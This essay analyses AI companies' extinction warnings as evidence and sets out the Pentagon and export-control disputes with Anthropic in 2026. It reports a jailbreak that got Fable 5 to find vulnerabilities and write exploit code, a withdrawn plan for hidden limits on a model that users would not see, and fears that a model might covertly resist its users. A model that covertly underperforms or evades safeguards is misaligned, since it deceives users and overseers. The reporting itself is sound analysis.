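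The last conclusion, that the state may act, requires a measure that is lawful and would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks. The company need not be hostile, just as a state may close an unsafe dam whose owner means no harm. A product's danger can therefore justify a safety measure, but it isn't enough to justify a measure that the law reserves for saboteurs.

### How far a warning should move an estimate

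How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman uses the same quantity to analyse expert testimony. The rule for applying it, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a company's product is seriously dangerous. The regulator also thinks the company would issue a general warning with probability 0.8 if the product were dangerous and 0.4 if it were safe. A warning is therefore twice as likely if the product is dangerous, so it raises the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%.

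Of 1,000 such products, 50 would be dangerous. Companies would warn about 40 of those 50, but also about 380 of the 950 safe ones, so only 40 of the 420 warnings would be about a dangerous product. The table shows this case and two others. All the probabilities are illustrative, not estimates about any real company.

| Evidence | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous products with this evidence (of 50) | Safe products with this evidence (of 950) | Chance of danger afterwards |
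|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
| General warning that is also good marketing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 35 | 570 | 5.8% |
| Specific, tested disclosure | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |

The second row is for people who think the labs frighten the public to impress customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this point about extinction warnings. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, explains that the pitch works because a machine that could wipe out humanity sounds like one that could also do many people's jobs and raise profits. If they are right, a company with a harmless product would have nearly as much reason to warn as a company with a dangerous one, so the warning would barely change the estimate.

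Interests of this kind can have large effects. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers sensibly discount praise from the company-funded reports. An AI company's warning is harder to classify because it makes the product look powerful as well as unsafe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. Someone who thinks it was a blunder should give it a much higher ratio than someone who thinks it was marketing.

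Even if the warnings are mostly marketing, they aren't evidence that the product is safe. In the table, the regulator ends up slightly more worried than before. For a warning to be evidence of safety, companies with safe products would have to issue it more often than companies with dangerous ones. That could happen if a company with a dangerous product kept quiet for fear of lawsuits while a company with a weak product issued warnings to make it seem powerful, but a critic would have to argue that this is the case.

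The disclosure in the bottom row carries weight because of the 0.02, which is low because a company with a safe product will seldom have test results showing that the product can do something dangerous. Other people can also check such results. Goldman says a layperson's best evidence about an expert is often a record of claims that only experts could assess at first but that anyone could check later. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which people there will be able to verify by looking up. Experts can't build such a record from forecasts of extinction, though they can from forecasts of smaller steps towards it.

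In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reports that Huang thinks the forecasters already have a record and that it is "literally horrible". Scribner adds that Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, calls estimates like his a "wild guess". Coxon's resignation post belongs with the general warnings. In a *Fortune* (2026) article, the reporter Ian Krietzberg complains that Coxon is "not revealing non-public information" about the practices that alarmed him.

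The 57% applies only to the danger the company tested for. If a company shows that its model can break into computer networks, the regulator should worry much more about break-ins and only a little more about human extinction.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely the regulator thought the danger was before the disclosure. If the initial estimate was 0.1% instead of 5%, the same disclosure raises it to only 2.4%. So two officials can agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the danger. No evidence can change the estimate of someone who starts from exactly 0%, as Huang says he does, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. He presumably means that the chance is negligible.

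### Why several colleagues are not several witnesses

Three Anthropic researchers made roughly the same point within a day or so, which sounds more convincing than one researcher making it. If their warnings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 8, which would raise the regulator's 5% to about 30%.

Goldman shows what is wrong with multiplying them. Let H be the claim that AI is seriously dangerous, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. The ratio for the pair is then

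P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last fraction measures how much the second expert's agreement adds to the evidence. If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The extreme case is a guru's slavish follower, but a colleague who agrees with the first expert 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also adds nothing. If two of the three researchers are reflectors, the regulator's probability for the claim stays at 9.5%. If the second and third researchers each contribute a ratio of 1.2, it rises to about 13%.

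People's opinions can depend on each other even when nobody copies. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way a chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When a chicken walks by, Dawn says it is female and the millions say it is male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should put the chances at about even, because the millions count as only one opinion. His test is that a second person's view adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first person's.

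By that test, the Anthropic researchers' agreement is some evidence, but not three times as much as a single opinion. The company attracts people who already worry about AI, and they discuss the same arguments and see many of the same results. Anyone who knew this and had read Coxon's post could have guessed that some colleagues would agree with it.

Some philosophers would give the colleagues more credit. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, says that a person who checks a source before relying on it provides some evidence that the source is reliable. *When experts disagree* (2006) goes further and rejects Goldman's principle about dependent opinions, arguing that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even Goldman allows that a colleague adds weight if they hear the first person's reasons, look for flaws that person missed and find none. Given his job, Hubinger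 may well have done this, but an outsider can't easily tell how hard he looked.

The posts are much stronger evidence that people at Anthropic fear AI than that their fear is justified. Coxon mainly claimed that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm this from direct experience.

Outsiders' opinions are more useful, but people who are outsiders in every sense are hard to find. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also sees a meaningful risk. He has no job at Anthropic to protect. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes an old interview according to which he and Amodei were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team in 2017. Alexander also cites many academics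 who share the worry and have never worked for an AI company, which makes them better witnesses. Even they may have learned it from the same few arguments, and if so, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for a layperson to detect than a financial interest.

The witnesses' confidence also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other people's agreement should probably raise your confidence only if they are more confident than you were. An official who already put the risk at 30% probably has no reason to raise that estimate after hearing an expert put it at 12%.

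### What a rival's silence shows

If a warning is evidence of danger, the absence of a warning must be evidence of safety. With the probabilities used for a general warning, a company stays silent with probability 0.2 if its product is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the regulator's probability that the product is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%.

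This only works if the rival would have spoken as readily as the company that did. If the rival's lawyers remove every mention of catastrophe, it will say nothing whether or not its product is dangerous, and the regulator should stay at 5%. A disclosure backed by tests can be evidence against the silent company too. If one lab shows that its model can break into well-defended networks, a rival's model of similar ability can probably do so as well, and the rival may not have tested for this or may not have published the results. A government that acts only against the lab that spoke is in effect treating the other labs' silence as evidence of safety.

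### Must the warnings be either true or deceptive?

Critics often argue that if AI companies' warnings are true, the state should take control of the technology, and if they are false, the companies are deceiving the public. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Gizmodo says readers can either dismiss him as unserious or take the executives at their word and ask what can be done to stop them.

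In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compares AI companies to a fertiliser company that announces its product is a carcinogen that could kill millions, then keeps shipping it. Baker thinks a company that believed this would shut down. He suggests that AI companies issue their warnings for other reasons, namely to gain subsidies, protection from lawsuits and a good story for investors before they sell shares. Huang has also said that AI leaders who tell doomsday stories must have ulterior motives.

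LaBossiere separates sincerity from truth, which the dilemma conflates. The companies may be right, they may be lying, or they may sincerely believe something false. They could also tell what he calls a "true lie", if they don't believe their warning that AI will kill us all but it does so anyway. Proof that an executive exaggerated to raise money would therefore not settle whether the danger is real. The If Anyone Builds It website advocates stopping the race to superintelligence. Its page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* agrees that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave.

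The warnings are also stated as probabilities, which fit neither half of the dilemma well. If Hubinger puts the risk at 10% and humanity survives to 2036, that won't show that he was wrong or that he lied.

A warning can also be true only of future systems. Altman made his 2015 remark years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. If he was right, governments had good reason to prepare rules for future systems, but they learned nothing from his remark about any product then on sale. Baker's fertiliser is different because it is already in use.

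The warning may also be true of the whole industry. Suppose five companies made the carcinogenic fertiliser and one of them closed. If the other four expanded to meet the demand, just as many people would fall ill. LaBossiere doesn't accept this as an excuse. He compares a lab to a neighbour whose home project has a decent chance of blowing up the street, and who says that somebody else would build it if he didn't. LaBossiere replies that the neighbourhood could stop everybody, much as countries made agreements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He is right that the excuse doesn't entitle anyone to carry on. But one lab can't stop the others, and governments can, so his reply supports rules that bind every lab and gives no reason to single out the one that gave the warning.

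The companies may also be sincere but mistaken. This is roughly Newport's view of the extinction claim, since he suspects that leaders such as Altman and Amodei have a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. LaBossiere would stop the neighbour even if he were mistaken, provided the rest of the street couldn't tell. He adds that even a harmless neighbour has no right to keep insisting that he must try to kill everyone. That argument fits a man who makes threats better than it fits a lab that says it is trying to avoid the disaster. Newport also wants action, but his reason is that he expects reckless agents to do serious damage well short of extinction. He would want it even if no lab had mentioned extinction.

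Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop. Someone who holds that view can accuse AI researchers of scaremongering, but can't also cite their warning as proof that the product is dangerous.

### The case for acting on a warning

Officials still have reason to consider the warnings, because developers know things that nobody else does. Goldman compares judging an expert with judging an eyewitness, where a juror can ask whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. AI developers are similarly well placed to observe their models, since they use them for months before release and know which tests they failed. Developers should therefore be less likely than outsiders to raise a false alarm about a safe product, which increases the likelihood ratio of any sincere warning they give.

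The public warnings may even be too mild. In a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard "the same people express fear privately". This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, officials who hear only the public statements should assume that the speakers are more worried than they sound. Developers have the greatest advantage over outsiders in judging the models they already have. None of them has seen a superintelligence, so on extinction they are forecasting like everyone else, although with better information about how fast the models are improving.

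A state also needn't wait for certainty or proof of bad intentions before acting. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares the labs to a man called Tom, who tells a neighbour that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in their building. The article argues that the only sane response is to call 911, even if the neighbour suspects Tom is lying, because wrongly ignoring him would be so much worse than a wasted emergency visit. The writer is himself sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but still thinks the companies' statements are cause for alarm.

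This is the best argument for acting on a warning, and we can calculate when it succeeds. A measure that costs $8 billion and reliably prevents a $100 billion harm is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 8%. The regulator who began at 5% should therefore not take it before hearing a warning. A general warning raises the estimate to 9.5%, which is enough, but a warning that is also good marketing raises it to only 5.8%, which isn't. If the measure cost $30 billion, only the tested disclosure would justify it, while at $2 billion the regulator should have taken it before anyone gave a warning.

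The $2 billion case is a weak basis for using the warnings against a particular company. Human extinction would be so great a loss that even a very small chance of it could justify expensive precautions. But the more a critic relies on the size of the catastrophe, the less it matters who warned of it, because a state that reasons this way had grounds to act before any company spoke and has the same grounds to act against companies that say nothing.

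A warning matters most when a decision is finely balanced, or when the measure being considered would produce better evidence. Tom's neighbour is asking the police to look at what is in the flat, not to convict Tom on his remark alone. If officials inspect a lab after a general warning, they may find test results that should count as much as a disclosure, or that the company had no evidence for its warning.

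## Did the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rest on its warnings?

The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was about a contract and trust, not human extinction. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, made the case in a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026. Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, later reviewed the memo in detail, and none of the reasons she found in it was a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Michael did hold Anthropic's public statements against it, but he objected to how the company had aired the dispute in the press.

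### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

Most of the facts were undisputed. Lin set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the military's version, Claude Gov, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

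The quarrel began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. These claims were about the limits of a current product, not the risk of extinction. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

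Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

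About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 9 March it sued in Lin's court over section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and it petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over section 4713 of title 41.

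### What the two statutes require

Congress wrote section 3252 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, so as to spy on it or stop it working properly. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of who might do this.

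Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

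Section 4713 dates from 2018 and covers a wider range of technology. Its definition is similar to section 3252's, but it has "any person" instead of "an adversary" and adds the words "extract data, or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out the procedure. Two senior officials must recommend the exclusion and supply a risk assessment, the company gets notice and 30 days to respond, and the secretary must make the same findings about necessity and milder measures. In an emergency he may act first and complete these steps later, as Hegseth did. Anthropic argued that Congress had in mind companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software firm, and Huawei, a Chinese telecoms firm, and that no government had publicly used the section before.

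A general warning could not meet either definition on its own. Both definitions are about what somebody might do to a system, but a warning that future AI may escape human control describes a system going wrong without anyone sabotaging it. An official who quoted the warning would still have to name a person who might tamper with the system.

A capability disclosure could be more useful to the government. If a company revealed that outsiders could plant hidden instructions in its model, officials would have evidence that a hostile person could use the model to subvert a military system. Anthropic's later admission to investors that people have got around its safeguards is evidence of roughly this kind, but it's weak evidence for singling out Anthropic because people jailbreak its rivals' models too. Officials would also still have to show that no measure milder than exclusion would be enough.

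### The reasons in Michael's memo

Michael combined complaints about Anthropic's behaviour with fears about what it might do to its models. The table lists his main reasons and Lin's assessment of them.

| Michael's reason | What it rests on | Lin's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms went beyond the law and gave it an "operational veto" | Its contract position | The same limits had applied for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern |
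| Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations | Its conduct in negotiations | The claim came from a discussion of how the Pentagon could obtain exceptions to the limits |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude during a military operation | An executive's remark to a software vendor | The company took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon it had no objection |
| Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" | Its public speech about the dispute | The First Amendment protects such speech |
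| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | An assumed technical ability | Anthropic cannot reach a model after deployment, and the government stopped relying on this claim |
| AI models are opaque, and a new version could contain hidden flaws | The nature of the technology | The Pentagon tests each version first, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models |

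The record officials gave the court included *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay in which Amodei warns of catastrophe. Michael also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO" among his reasons for distrust, a phrase broad enough to cover the essay. But Lin discusses the essay for its passages on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were the subject of the contract talks. She describes no attempt by the government to use what Amodei wrote about engineered plagues or runaway AI.

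The Pentagon's complaint about opacity comes closest to Anthropic's warnings, because opacity is also one reason safety researchers fear losing control of AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that Justice Department lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. But officials didn't need Anthropic to tell them this, and it is just as true of OpenAI's models.

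Another faint connection to the warnings is that Hegseth accused Anthropic in his post of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as an existential risk. So he disliked the outlook behind many of the warnings, but that does not mean he believed them and acted on them.

### Lin's injunction and judgment

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. According to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, she thought the measures were probably "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

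Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August, without a trial because she found no material facts in dispute. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had done the paperwork, and both had attacked the company's ideology. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms privately. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and the private negotiations had stayed respectful.

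She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them. Michael had assumed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Given the chance, the company could readily have answered that it has no access to deployed models.

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts and hacking, not open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measures were available but did not discuss any. Michael made the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, though the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close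 here."

The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all dealings with Anthropic. It won on a few points, including defeating Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin declared the measures unlawful, set aside the designation and issued a permanent injunction, but allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts lawfully. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The government's appeal against the March injunction was already on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the other case.

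On Lin's account, then, Anthropic's speech explains why officials wanted to punish the company. It gave them no evidence that Claude was dangerous.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The judges in Washington were more favorable to the government from the start. On 8 April, a panel of three refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they sped up the case because they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The panel was deciding who should bear the risk while the case continued, so it didn't have to decide how dangerous Anthropic was.

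The panel ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term the department considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

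Much of the case depended on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. A company can do either with good intentions. The majority therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

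Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also pointed out that the majority's reading makes any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable a certain danger, rather than a possible one. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her worry. The concern is reasonable, since ordinary software that stops working when a licence expires seems to fit the majority's definition. The government would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary.

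On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts under section 4713, while Lin's judgment blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' other business.

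The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it wanted to punish a critic, and the majority in Washington thought it wanted a contract term. Either explanation could be true even if nobody in the government feared the catastrophes Anthropic warned about. The majority's reading also makes the company's beliefs about AI largely irrelevant, because it sets motive aside.

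### Can a military rely on this supplier?

The government's best argument is that a military has to know its equipment will work in a crisis. Anthropic trains its models to follow particular values, and it told the D.C. Circuit that it can influence their behavior before deployment. It also believes that some military uses conflict with its founding purpose. A company with that belief might train a model to resist those uses, believing that it was preventing harm. The Pentagon cannot check for this by reading the model's weights, and a commander would struggle to detect the problem in the middle of an operation.

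By the summer the government had moved to roughly this position. It told Lin that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model", even if the company accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the supplier might be reason enough. This argument has some merit, because a defence ministry doesn't have to wait for a supplier to fail it before buying elsewhere.

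A finding of supply-chain risk is harder to justify. Lin noted that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had found no sign that Anthropic had tried. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model on realistic tasks before they deploy it, and government lawyers offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. If officials still didn't trust the company, they could stop using its products. The government answered that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. But Michael hadn't mentioned this problem in his memo, and Lin thought existing rules appeared to deal with it.

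Ben Thompson found better evidence for the government in Anthropic's plan, made in June and later withdrawn, to limit its Claude Fable 5 model on some requests about AI development in a way that users would not see. Thompson argued that this was the kind of conduct the label is about. He has a point, because Lin had asked why a company that openly insisted on its terms would turn to secret tampering, and Anthropic had planned to restrict a product without telling users when it did so. A hidden limit is also harder to catch in testing than a refusal, because a tester who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model isn't very good at the task.

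The plan is still limited evidence of how Anthropic would treat the military. It concerned requests about developing AI, not weapons or surveillance, and a company might treat commercial users in ways it would never treat the Pentagon. It also came three months after the designation, so it can't have been a reason for Hegseth's decision. The plan was later withdrawn, which makes it weaker evidence, although a customer might fairly worry that Anthropic had considered it at all. Under section 3252, the government would still need to show that an adversary might act maliciously. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 ignores motive, so a similar hidden limit in a model for the Pentagon would easily be covered.

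### A risk and essential

Anthropic responded that the Pentagon had called it both a security risk and essential to national security. In the same meeting, Hegseth had threatened to designate the company a security risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act. He then let the military keep using Claude for up to six months. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

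The threats aren't strictly contradictory. A country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that is when it has most reason to want powers of compulsion. If the Pentagon's worry was that Anthropic would refuse to serve, both threats make sense, since one would force the company to cooperate and the other would replace it. They make much less sense if officials feared sabotage, because nobody who thought Anthropic might poison its models would want to force it to supply more of them. The reply therefore does little to weaken the complaint about reliability, but it greatly weakens the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage, which section 3252 requires.

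### Evidence from conduct and evidence from speech

Anthropic also argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and done the damage in secret. A public refusal is less likely from a saboteur than from an honest company, so it should make officials less suspicious of sabotage.

But a supplier can also be unreliable because it sincerely acts on its conscience. Officials could more plausibly fear this than a covert enemy, and Anthropic's argument fails to rebut that fear. A company that says it cannot in good conscience permit a use is probably more likely than others to train its model to resist that use. Anthropic's statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons were therefore some evidence of how Claude might behave in those areas.

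Conduct is much better evidence, because it shows what the company does when its principles and a customer's wishes conflict. In the government's favour, Claude had refused some tasks, an executive had asked about an operation, and Anthropic had made its plan for Fable 5. But there was no recorded tampering in two years of service, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Some of the refusals also look less sinister on inspection. Lin describes a 2025 case in which Claude turned down requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

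A supplier's warnings of extinction are almost no evidence of whether it will obey orders. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI on the day it punished Anthropic. If officials had thought the warning showed that a supplier was unreliable, they would have had the same reason to avoid OpenAI.

Michael did not take the warnings seriously either. When Anthropic researchers wrote in September that AI might kill everyone, he dismissed the idea but still maintained that the company was a supply-chain risk. These views are consistent, since a customer can distrust a supplier without believing its forecasts. But they make Michael, who wrote the justification for the designation, a poor example of a government believing an AI company's warnings. His remarks came six months after the memo, so they can't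 prove what he thought in March, but they are what one would expect from someone who had built his case on contract terms and trust.

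## Did Anthropic's warnings bring about the June 2026 export order?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two strongest models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep them from every foreign national. Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of its technology probably played a part, but a smaller and less direct one than some commentators suggested when they said the company had brought the ban on itself. Officials mostly said they acted because someone had got past the safeguards on one of the models and Anthropic wouldn't take that model down.

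### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

Anthropic's most alarming disclosure came in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The government did not respond with restrictions. By 19 April the National Security Agency was using the model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, told CNBC that Mythos was a "separate national security moment", Futurism reported.

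Talk of export controls began before the June launch. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes an Axios report that the White House had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to volunteer new models for up to 30 days of government testing before release.

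Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to refuse many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety, and said at launch that some jailbreaks would still get through. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

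Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

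The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing before about a national security threat. In a Politico report quoted by Mowshowitz, a senior White House official said officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". In both accounts, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic left the models running.

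The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

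### How the order ended

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the talks lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

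According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed in return to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although the classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

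A regulator might want terms like these after a fault in a product. None of the conditions that became public concerned Anthropic's statements about extinction or the future of AI.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

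Lutnick cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how he used them. The first covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order applied to all foreigners, and he didn't say which military-intelligence use he feared. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they said this provision requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

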